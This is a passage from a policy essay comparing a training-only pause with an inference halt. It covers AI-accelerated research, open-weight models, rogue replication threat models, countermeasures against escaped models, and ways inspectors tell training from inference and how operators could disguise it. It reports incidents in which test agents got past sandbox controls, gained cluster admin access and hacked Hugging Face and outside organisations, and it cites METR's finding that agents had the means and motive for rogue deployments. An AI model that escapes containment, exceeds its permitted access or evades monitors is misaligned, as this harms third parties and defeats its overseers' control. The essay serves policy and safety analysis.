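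The newer models behind that rise needed training, so under a pause the 46% might have risen slowly instead of doubling again, but it would not have fallen back to 23%. According to the same report, the typical OpenAI researcher, when offered a hypothetical trade, would rather have lost 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, than the coding agents.

People still make the big decisions. In OpenAI's September analysis, high-level planning was a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

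The best outside evidence of how much AI assistance speeds up research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

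The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

The 80% has met a more specific objection. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the argument is that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more chips to test their ideas, and that those chips deserve some of the credit. Counting them brings AI's share below 50%. Tadepalli uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

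software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes the work of AI agents, and R&D compute is the compute used to run experiments. Many of those experiments are small training runs, so the formula gives very different results for different pauses.

A pause on frontier pretraining alone could make algorithms improve faster. If the company moved the freed chips to experiments and doubled its R&D compute, software progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. That fits with Lifland's low estimate of the time gained by delaying one pretraining run. A ban broad enough to cut R&D compute to a tenth would slow progress to about 35% of its former rate, and the company would need 6.6 times as much research labour to make up for it. The exact numbers are unreliable because the formula is a simple guess about a complicated process, but the conclusion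 that experiments matter a great deal doesn't depend on the exact exponents. It also suggests that a pause on training can slow AI-run research quite a lot without touching inference, provided that it covers small runs as well as giant ones.

Some useful work needs no training. Agents can speed up the code that a future training run will use, build tests for future models and fix the systems that experiments run on. OpenAI's staff say that agents are already very good at fixing these systems, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions for researchers.

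Agents can also produce data. Ord describes how a developer could use long reasoning to generate proofs and programs, check them, and keep the best as training material for the next model. Generating and checking are inference. In the freed-compute example the chips produce 3D tokens, which is three times the size of the original training set, and since developers seem to be short of good text and not of text in general, even a carefully chosen tenth of that could be worth having. The final step, training on the data, has to wait for the pause to end. (Reinforcement learning uses model output in a similar way, through its rollouts.)

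A training-only pause, unlike the MIRI draft, would leave research on better algorithms legal. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run after a two-year pause would be as effective as one with 9 times the compute before it. If AI agents doubled the pace, the factor would be 81. If the lack of experiments halved it, the factor would be 3.

One reason to lean towards the lower numbers is that many ideas work in small tests but fail in large models, and only large runs show which. METR (2026) makes the related point that agents might find good solutions to the "textbook" or "toy" problems in AI research benchmarks and still be unable to improve algorithms that frontier companies have already heavily optimised. A long pause could leave many ideas untested at scale, most of them useless.

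### The case that stopping training is enough

Someone who supports a training-only pause can accept most of this and still think that inference should continue. Existing models have a track record that their successors lack. Millions of people have used the public ones and probed them for weaknesses. For internal models, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July 2026 were low. But METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so its assessment doesn't guarantee that risks would stay low after that date.

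The biggest jumps in capability also seem to come with new weights. Anthropic has an internal test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the then-unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Better tools may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it, and a year of clever prompting probably would not have brought Opus 4 to the same result.

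AlphaGo Zero also supports this side of the argument. Its network began with random weights, and search alone could not make such a network play Go well. The program became superhuman by repeatedly playing games with the help of search, then training the network to predict the search results. Ord counts about 1,160 rounds of this process. Under a training pause, the program would have stopped improving because its network could no longer learn from the search results.

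AI research may also continue under a training pause. The fear behind phrases like "recursive self-improvement" is of a loop in which better models do better research, which produces better models. But during a training pause the models doing the research don't get any smarter, so their discoveries accumulate at a roughly steady rate instead of compounding. Cheaper inference could still speed up research a little by letting developers run more copies of the models, and so could better tools. The lack of compounding seems to be the best argument for a training-only pause, and warnings about AI research during a pause tend to omit it. A training-only pause still leaves the problem of what happens when it ends, which gets worse the longer the pause lasts.

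Some people doubt that recursive self-improvement is so powerful. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) gives a sceptic's view. If the sceptics are right, the research that running models do is less of a threat, but the case for any pause is also weaker.

Under a pause limited to training, schools, hospitals and businesses would also keep the AI services they rely on. Safety researchers need models to study and can use agents for some of that work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, and that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the point about defence doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. An inference halt would take commercial models away from the people who patch software, while attackers with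 downloaded or stolen copies might keep using them.

An agent that can debug an alignment experiment can also debug a capabilities experiment, so whether inference during a pause makes the world safer depends on what companies ask their agents to do. Staff contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes this partly to new hires and partly to a security incident in July. The increase shows that priorities can shift, but a training-only pause would not require companies to shift them toward safety.

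The case for pausing only training is weakest if existing models have already crossed a dangerous line. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and saw only the public version. Even if she is right, the threshold concerns the speed of progress, not the harm current models could do directly. A strict training pause would slow that progress considerably, but a pause on pretraining alone might not.

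### What evidence would settle it

Much of this disagreement is about facts that companies could measure. The most useful experiment would be to freeze one model and retest it every few months with the best available tools, instructions and inference budget. If its scores kept rising nearly as fast as those of newly trained models, a training pause would hold back capabilities much less than its supporters hope. If its scores levelled off within a few weeks, the supporters would be mostly right. The tests would have to be hard enough to show the difference, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

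A company could test how much AI research would continue under a training-only pause by giving a team of agents plenty of inference but very little compute for experiments, letting them work for a few months, and then trying their ideas in a full-sized training run. A large gain would mean that such a pause sets up a dangerous jump in capabilities when training resumes, while a small one would support Tadepalli's emphasis on R&D compute. The experiment has to happen before a pause because it ends with a training run.

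Incident records would help show how much risk comes from running more copies of existing models. If serious incidents rise in proportion to the hours agents run, ten times as many copies will mean roughly ten times as many incidents, even without a new model. If incidents cluster around the arrival of more capable models and then decline as developers fix the problems, new training is the main source of risk. Companies have the logs to work this out, but they would need to separate the effects of longer hours from those of wider permissions, since an agent that is only allowed to read files can run all year and do little damage.

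Finally, outsiders would have to know what the companies' internal models can do. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them in the near term. Without this disclosure, a government could pause training based on what public models can do and leave a considerably stronger model running inside the company that built it.

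## Would either halt reach downloaded or escaped models?

Neither halt would reach every downloaded or escaped model, because an order to stop only works on whoever controls the machine. A provider can switch off its own service, but not a copy on somebody else's computer. A downloaded model runs without an internet connection and keeps running if the developer withdraws the licence.

A training-only pause doesn't try to stop these copies. It does affect how good the next downloadable models will be.

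### Open-weight models

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests of ability. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two came out more than eight months apart, but closed models released in between had already made up much of the difference.

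Open models may lag by more than four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private figure probably better reflects performance on unfamiliar work, since developers can tune models towards public tests and the questions can leak into training data. Both figures also leave out the stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

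But an open-weight model can do harm without being the best. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. According to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece, Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight hacking system against Taiwanese government websites.

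Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware, but far less than a frontier data centre holds. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing each one in four bits, a common way to shrink a model with some loss of quality, brings the weights to 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill eighteen of them. A university, a medium-sized company or a criminal group with a cloud account could manage that.

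Under the MIRI draft treaty, a cluster large enough to hold Kimi K3 could go undeclared. The treaty would make owners declare any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, which looks just low enough to cover an H100 cluster that could hold the model. But the limit is based on speed, and a large model first needs enough memory. The H200, a later version of the H100, is about as fast and has 141 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen H200s could hold the model without exceeding the limit.

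Smaller models are even easier to run. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, at four bits each, take up less than 60 gigabytes and fit on one H100. Epoch AI scores this model at 140.8 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 126.0. So anyone with one data-centre chip can run a model well past the level at which the signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted to stop.

An inference halt would still reach some open-weight use, because many people use these models through hosting companies instead of downloading them. Epoch AI's data include versions of Kimi and GLM models served by Fireworks and Together, two companies that sell access to other developers' models. A government could order such hosts to stop, as it could any other provider. The order would not affect people who run the models on their own machines, and users who want to avoid notice would presumably be the first to switch to doing so.

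The gap between open and closed models also limits how long halting a closed model is useful. If a government takes one offline while other developers keep training, a downloadable model of similar ability should appear about four to ten months later, and nobody could recall it. A training pause that covered every developer would prevent this, though it would leave today's open-weight models running. A pause that covered only the leading American companies would not prevent it, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. An inference halt therefore needs a broad training pause to stay useful.

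Even a wide training pause would be hard to enforce against fine-tuning on private machines. Barnett and colleagues list two technical remedies: models that nobody can fine-tune for new dangerous abilities, and models that run only on particular hardware, which would make leaked weights of little use. They give both their lowest readiness rating, meaning that no working prototypes exist. Restricting the release of weights needs no new technology, but it has to happen before the release. Barnett and colleagues warn that regulation afterwards would have to be much more invasive and might be impossible.

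### Escaped actions and escaped weights

People use "escape" for two different events. In the first, an agent acts outside the environment its developer allowed, while its weights stay on the developer's machines. Even if the agent is changing files on a server in another country, it stops when the developer stops the model. Somebody still has to clean up, because programs the agent left behind may keep running and passwords it took may still work. But ordinary programs can't generate new plans unless a model is still directing them.

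In the other kind of escape, the model's weights are copied to a server the developer doesn't control. The model can then run there, and nothing the developer does on its own systems will stop it.

The incidents that companies described in 2026 were of the first kind. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of this activity to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI stopped the test runs, and an earlier company statement, OpenAI (2026), adds that it deactivated and encrypted the model and withdrew researchers' access. Those steps would have done nothing about a copy on someone else's hardware.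 (OpenAI also paused part of its training.)

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and entered an outside organisation's real systems. These too were unauthorised actions, and Anthropic describes no loss of weights.

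Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) fairly describes the agents in its headline, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a model was loose on the internet and could not be recalled.

In its accounts, OpenAI doesn't report that any weights left, but it doesn't expressly rule this out. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the company has since tightened access to model weights. The agents may therefore have been closer to getting weights out than the distinction between escaped actions and escaped weights suggests. There may also be incidents that outsiders haven't heard about. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

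A developer that can stop a model also has to know when to do so. OpenAI's agents first broke into an outside service on 9 July, but the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July. One OpenAI team had noticed signs of misbehaviour in late May, but the people who later handled the response didn't understand what those signs meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

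When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Until OpenAI connected the attack to its model on 20 July, a government that wanted to halt the model responsible would have had to guess which one it was or halt many models at once.

The research institute RAND met the same problem in a crisis exercise. Participants acted as senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only in the second turn, about a week later in the game. RAND's *Infinite Potential* lists working out who was responsible as a key need, because it shaped the international response.

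### What an escaped model would need to survive

METR researchers described this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Vermeer's RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), cites it among scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies. To last, such a model would need hardware, a way to pay for it, and a way to avoid being shut down.

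The hardware is the most visible of these. A model the size of Kimi K3 would need those eighteen H100s or their equivalent, with fast connections between them. Hacked home computers would be a poor substitute, because a large model split between them would spend most of its time waiting for data to cross the internet. A strong escaped model would therefore probably need rented servers or a company's own cluster, which are far fewer to check than home computers. A small model could run on many more machines, which would make it harder to find.

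If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, eighteen would cost $54 an hour, or about $470,000 a year. That is a lot for an escaped model with no money of its own, but it could earn the money by doing many jobs in parallel, because the same chips can serve many conversations at once. Using someone else's chips without permission would avoid the bill, but the owner might notice the missing capacity.

The model must also spread faster than people can find it. Suppose that each month the existing copies acquire enough hardware to add a fraction *g* to their number, and that authorities find and remove a fraction *s*. The number of copies after a month is then

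N × (1 + *g* − *s*).

The population shrinks if *s* is larger than *g*, even if no single operation finds every copy, and grows if *g* is larger. In practice, neither rate would stay constant. The copies that are easiest to find would be removed first, and a model able to learn from the losses might hide the rest better.

None of the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic described met these conditions. The most recent broad assessment of what agents could do is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal model. It found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments". An agent could have a motive without wanting freedom, because training rewards models for pursuing a task aggressively and extra computing power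 helps with almost any task, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains.

A rogue deployment of this kind is somewhere between the two kinds of escape, because the model runs without permission but on its developer's own hardware. Cutting the power would stop it, but switching off the public service and staff access might not, because the rogue copy uses neither. METR's finding covers small deployments and predates the July incidents and the newer models, so it may understate what agents can do now.

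Two other routes make escape easier or unnecessary. If a government stole the weights, it could supply data centres, money and protection from the start. Open-weight models don't have to be stolen, because anyone can download one, connect it to tools and leave it running. For models that trail the frontier by some months, the security of the developer's machines therefore no longer matters, and the only remaining obstacles are those a model would face after escaping.

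### What could reach the copies

Cloud providers offer the most precise control. They have a customer's payment details, can see roughly how much computing the customer uses, and can close the account within minutes. But they first have to identify which account to close. Renting a server with eight AI chips is common, and an escaped model might rent one through a company or a person who asks few questions. Strict identity checks would help, but they would have to cover small providers in many countries, or the model could use one that didn't check.

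Controls on chips would help investigators look for copies running outside the big cloud providers. Barnett and colleagues think governments could already track shipments from manufacturers and inspect data centres. Chips that securely report their own location are much further from use. If investigators can trace a copy to a particular building, they can cut the power, though this also cuts off everyone else who uses the building. Vermeer thinks a power cut to one site or region would usually be better than a global measure when the targets are known.

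Vermeer's study examines how to respond to an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It covers only measures that the United States could conceivably take alone and quickly. That excludes cutting power to individual data centres, so its pessimistic findings don't apply to one escaped model on a few rented servers.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and the main targets, large computing facilities, might be among the better shielded buildings. There is no practical way to find out how much would break without trying it.

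Each explosion would produce a field stronger than three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. By the same arithmetic, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500. The pulses would probably damage power grids more reliably than computers, and people might need those grids more than the AI did. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all the conditions that would make this worthwhile would be met.

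Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- *Routing.* Backbone network operators could stop exchanging the information that directs traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all the largest operators at once, and most of them are probably abroad.
- *Names.* Operators could shut down the root servers of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them have headquarters in the United States, so this looks more manageable. Most lookups would probably fail after a day. But the directory exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use the numbers.
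- *Physical links.* Disconnecting the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, though, as well as satellites and private networks, so some traffic would find another way.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of essential industries. Vermeer expects massive economic harm unless countries have prepared.

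The last option is specialised AI. One proposed type, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down the rogue copies and delete them. It would have to be strong enough to defeat them but stay under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. Its big advantage would be that its owners could openly give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to find machines where it could. Vermeer rates specialised AI as more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative and warns that it could become a second problem.

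### Would a wide inference halt help?

Part of the case for a wide inference halt is that it could help contain escaped models. If operators stopped all large-scale inference, escaped copies on rented chips would stop too, and any copies still running would have less hardware to move to. The halt could also make them easier to find. A cluster running an escaped model normally looks much like other AI clusters, but it would stand out if every other AI cluster in the building were idle.

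Putting invented rates into the formula above shows how much this could matter. If the copies increase by 25% a month and authorities remove 30%, the population shrinks by 5% a month and takes more than a year to halve. If the halt makes hardware scarce enough to cut the increase to 10%, the population shrinks by 20% a month and halves in about three months. The halt also stops some copies on its first day, which reduces the population further.

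But the removal rate may not stay at 30%, because defenders use AI too. Before OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the July attack and reconstruct what happened with open-source models it ran itself. TechCentral.ie identifies the tool as a Chinese model hosted by Hugging Face. If a halt took away such tools and the removal rate fell to 10%, the population in the example would stop shrinking. So a wide halt helps against escaped models only if it slows their spread more than it slows their removal.

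Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the breach that every defender needs broad access to AI. Willison likewise argues that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. The Washington Free Beacon argues against pausing AI development in general, on the grounds that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while attacks are already common. This objection is much stronger against a wide inference halt, because a training-only pause would leave defenders with the tools they have.

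How much a halt would weaken defenders depends on what it covers. If only public AI services went offline, a company that hosted its own model could carry on, as Hugging Face did. Companies that rely on a commercial service would lose their tools, and they may be the ones with the least security expertise. If the halt covered every large cluster, self-hosted tools would also go offline unless they ran on smaller systems. The hunting programs in Vermeer's study, whose main advantage is the computing power their owners can give them, would go offline too. A government could exempt defenders, but it would then have to make sure that nothing else was running on the exempt machines.

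The other weakness is that a halt enforced at large data centres would miss a model on a single chip in an office, and perhaps one on the sixteen H200s that can hold Kimi K3. It would work best against the largest escaped models, which are also the most dangerous, and worst against small ones. Small models will become more common as developers learn to fit more ability into fewer parameters. Enforcement would then have to reach personal computers, and Barnett and colleagues give their lowest rating to the technology for monitoring or restricting them. They hope to exempt consumer computers from a halt, but they don't expect that to be possible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

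## Can inspectors tell training from inference?

Inspectors could probably recognise ordinary pretraining on a large cluster. They would have more trouble recognising reinforcement learning, or any training that the operator had disguised. A training-only pause depends on telling training from inference because the same chips can do both, and the pause forbids only training.

If all large-scale AI computing is halted, inspectors don't need to tell training from inference. They only have to confirm that the chips are off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, present this as the trivial solution, but note that it would also stop AI work that may be valuable or even critical. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat complete shutdown as a reliable fallback when monitoring leaves doubts. They expect governments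 to be more willing to join an agreement if more refined checks make shutdown unnecessary.

The halt must be nearly total to keep this advantage, because checking what exempt chips are doing may be harder than looking for training. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence.

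### What the two workloads look like

Ordinary training differs from inference in several ways that someone outside the machine can measure:

- *Traffic between chips.* In large training runs, groups of chips process different data and then combine their corrections to the weights, called gradients, at every step. Scher and Thiergart work this out for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Each group of 128 H100s would have to send 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. The same group doing inference would take in about 85 kilobytes of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.
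- *Memory.* Inference has to store the weights and some working data about the text in view. Training also stores gradients, intermediate results and usually running averages of past gradients. At the end of each step it rewrites the weights, which keeps the memory busy while the rest of the chip does little. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this brief, quiet moment gives training away more than anything else.
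- *Length and regularity.* A large training run can repeat the same cycle for weeks. About once a second it switches between heavy computing and exchanging gradients, and the building's power draw rises and falls in time with it. An inference server adds and drops requests all the time, so its power draw is irregular.
- *Outputs.* A public service sends a constant stream of text out of the building. A pretraining run need not send out anything until the weights are finished. A data centre that uses a lot of power and sends out very little deserves a closer look, although a company's own agents may also do most of their work inside the building.

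### Why reinforcement learning is hard to spot

A model with N parameters generates rollouts at 2N operations per token, and training on them takes 6N. If the developer trains on every rollout, generation accounts for

2N ÷ (2N + 6N) = 25% of the operations.

Developers may discard many rollouts, for instance because the task was too easy to teach the model anything. If they keep one in ten, they generate ten tokens for each one they train on, and the share becomes

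20N ÷ (20N + 6N) = 77%.

Both figures leave out the reference model that some methods also run. They also understate what an inspector would see, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, rollouts take up most of the stage's running time.

A developer could also generate the rollouts in one data centre and update the weights in another. The generating site would then look much like a chatbot service, with text going in and text coming out. But the usual update method is designed for rollouts from the current version of the model, so the generating site needs regular deliveries of new weights, which a service running a finished model doesn't. Inspectors who can't tell a rollout from a customer's request could look for those deliveries.

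### Distillation and models that keep learning

Distillation trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters generates 100 billion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters trains on them once. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10²² operations and training on them takes 6 × 10²¹, so inference makes up 93% of the computation. The training would fall below 10²² operations, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require permission.

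In distillation, the larger model could write its text in a fully inspected data centre, months before anyone trained a smaller model on it. No sensor in that data centre can detect whether somebody will later use the text for training. Other synthetic data, such as proofs and programs that a model has written and checked, raises the same difficulty. Because distillation mostly copies existing abilities, it probably threatens a pause more by putting strong abilities into models small enough to run almost anywhere than by advancing the frontier.

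A model that keeps learning after deployment is training while it serves customers, but the updates could be a tiny part of the total computation. If a service trained on 1% of the tokens it handled, the updates would take 0.06N operations for every 2N of inference, or about 3% of the computation. A pause that limits the size of training runs would need a rule on whether a year of such updates counts as one run. Requiring deployed weights to stay frozen would be simpler, but it would ban some harmless personalisation.

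### Checking records of training runs

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors check developers' own records of their training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a general version:

1. The operator keeps a register of what its chips do, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the work.
2. A verifier repeats parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust, and compares the results.
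3. The operator adds up the confirmed work and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

The last step, which researchers call compute accounting, matters most for a pause. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that this step lets developers prove they have not trained a model above some limit.

Inspectors can expose false entries in the register by repeating the work, but they can't detect work that the operator left out unless the totals are exact, and in practice they are not. For example, developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so their chips do more operations than the declared task strictly needs. An operator could pass off undeclared work as these extra operations.

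Power readings alone can leave room for hidden work, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. They found a working schedule that hid at least 41%. When the verifier could also repeat the declared work under known conditions, and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions they considered, the upper bound on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

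That is a big improvement, but 5.9% of a large data centre is still a lot of computing power. If the same fraction held for a cluster able to perform 10²⁵ operations a month, two months of hidden work could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴. The 5.9% would also cover the 3% that a model learning in use might need.

The method isn't ready either. It needs a computing site that rival governments would trust with their code and models, and nobody has built one. An operator could also design code and data to fool a partial re-run, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting this as an unsolved problem.

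### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could make a large training run impractical instead of trying to detect one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones outside, which could carry text but not gradients. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this version and a looser one, which sets an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them.

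Scher and Thiergart's example limit allows for cheats trying to send less data. Newer methods let each pod train for many steps before it shares anything, and compress what it shares. Scher and Thiergart assume that each technique cuts traffic by a factor of 100, which together reduces the traffic for Llama from 131 gigabytes a second to about 13 megabytes. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still slow such a run about a hundredfold, while leaving enough bandwidth for text.

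The gap could shrink further, because researchers are actively working on low-bandwidth training. Splitting the model's layers between pods also needs less traffic than copying the whole model to each. Even so, a run of this kind would process only 12.5 tokens a second in the paper's example, or 1,250 with a hundredfold saving, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

One isolated pod is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a pod of 128 would take about three months, and about nine days to reach the draft's post-training limit of 10²³. Link limits can stop thousands of chips from working as one, but inspectors would need smaller pods or a second method to enforce the draft's thresholds.

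The limits do hinder reinforcement learning spread across several pods. At 125 kilobytes a second, a new copy of Llama's weights would take about 75 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart would allow occasional fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours, because otherwise nobody could load a model. But a developer could avoid the wait with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If those came to a thousandth of the model's size, they would arrive in under two hours.

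Scher and Thiergart consider link limits one of the best options if governments need something soon. Existing networking equipment would be enough. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would have to check for hidden radio links. An operator who left the agreement could undo the limits by changing the equipment. Permitted services that handle images or video might need more bandwidth than the limits allow.

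### Classifying workloads

Cloud providers are in a good position to notice a customer's hidden training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a provider could do this from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. The software took the readings once a second and had no access to the customer's code or data. Taking them slows the customer's work by almost nothing, whereas a more detailed profiling tool would make it take 13 to 54 times as long.

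Over five rounds, the researchers devised ways to hide training and then taught the detection software to spot them. In the last round, the evader could study the software, run a copy of it, and switch to other work whenever the copy flagged its activity as suspicious. Such methods evaded detection up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained the software on them.

The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training, so a provider with 10,000 permitted jobs might have to investigate 300 of them. The provider could make the detector less sensitive, but would then miss more training. A customer could also split a training run between several providers, who would have to share what they saw to detect it. A provider that is also the AI developer could forge the readings. Preventing that would require chips with tamper-resistant counters, which do not exist yet.

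Inspectors can avoid the forgery problem by using their own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current it drew with 17 open-weight models. Like Rahman and Tajdari, they used examples to teach software to recognise training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe differently, first recording the operator's declared work and then flagging anything that didn't resemble it. This method needs no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

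Whole-building power meters would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a meter to look for training's one-second rhythm in power use and track it as it drifts.

| Study | What it measures | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tried | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | Nine kinds of GPU, up to eight at a time |
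| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One H200 |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected | One H200 running a very small model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power to a whole building | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day | Simulation |

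The best result in the table is also the easiest to sabotage. Kimpson used some of his recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. When he added 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of those recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Because the sensor detects the computation itself, the monitor also flagged a run that discarded every update. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that anyone has trained a model.

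The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising training cut its speed by 28% to 69%. The best way to evade the building's meter was to vary the amount of work in each step. In small-scale tests, this took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Most companies would find these losses painful, but a government determined to cheat might accept them.

None of these studies was designed to detect reinforcement learning. The closest test was Rahman and Tajdari's, which mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. Encouragingly, their software detected at least 87% of disguises of this general type after learning from other types. The building's meter might do worse, because a reinforcement learning run that spends most of its time on rollouts may not keep a steady rhythm.

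### Re-running samples of declared inference

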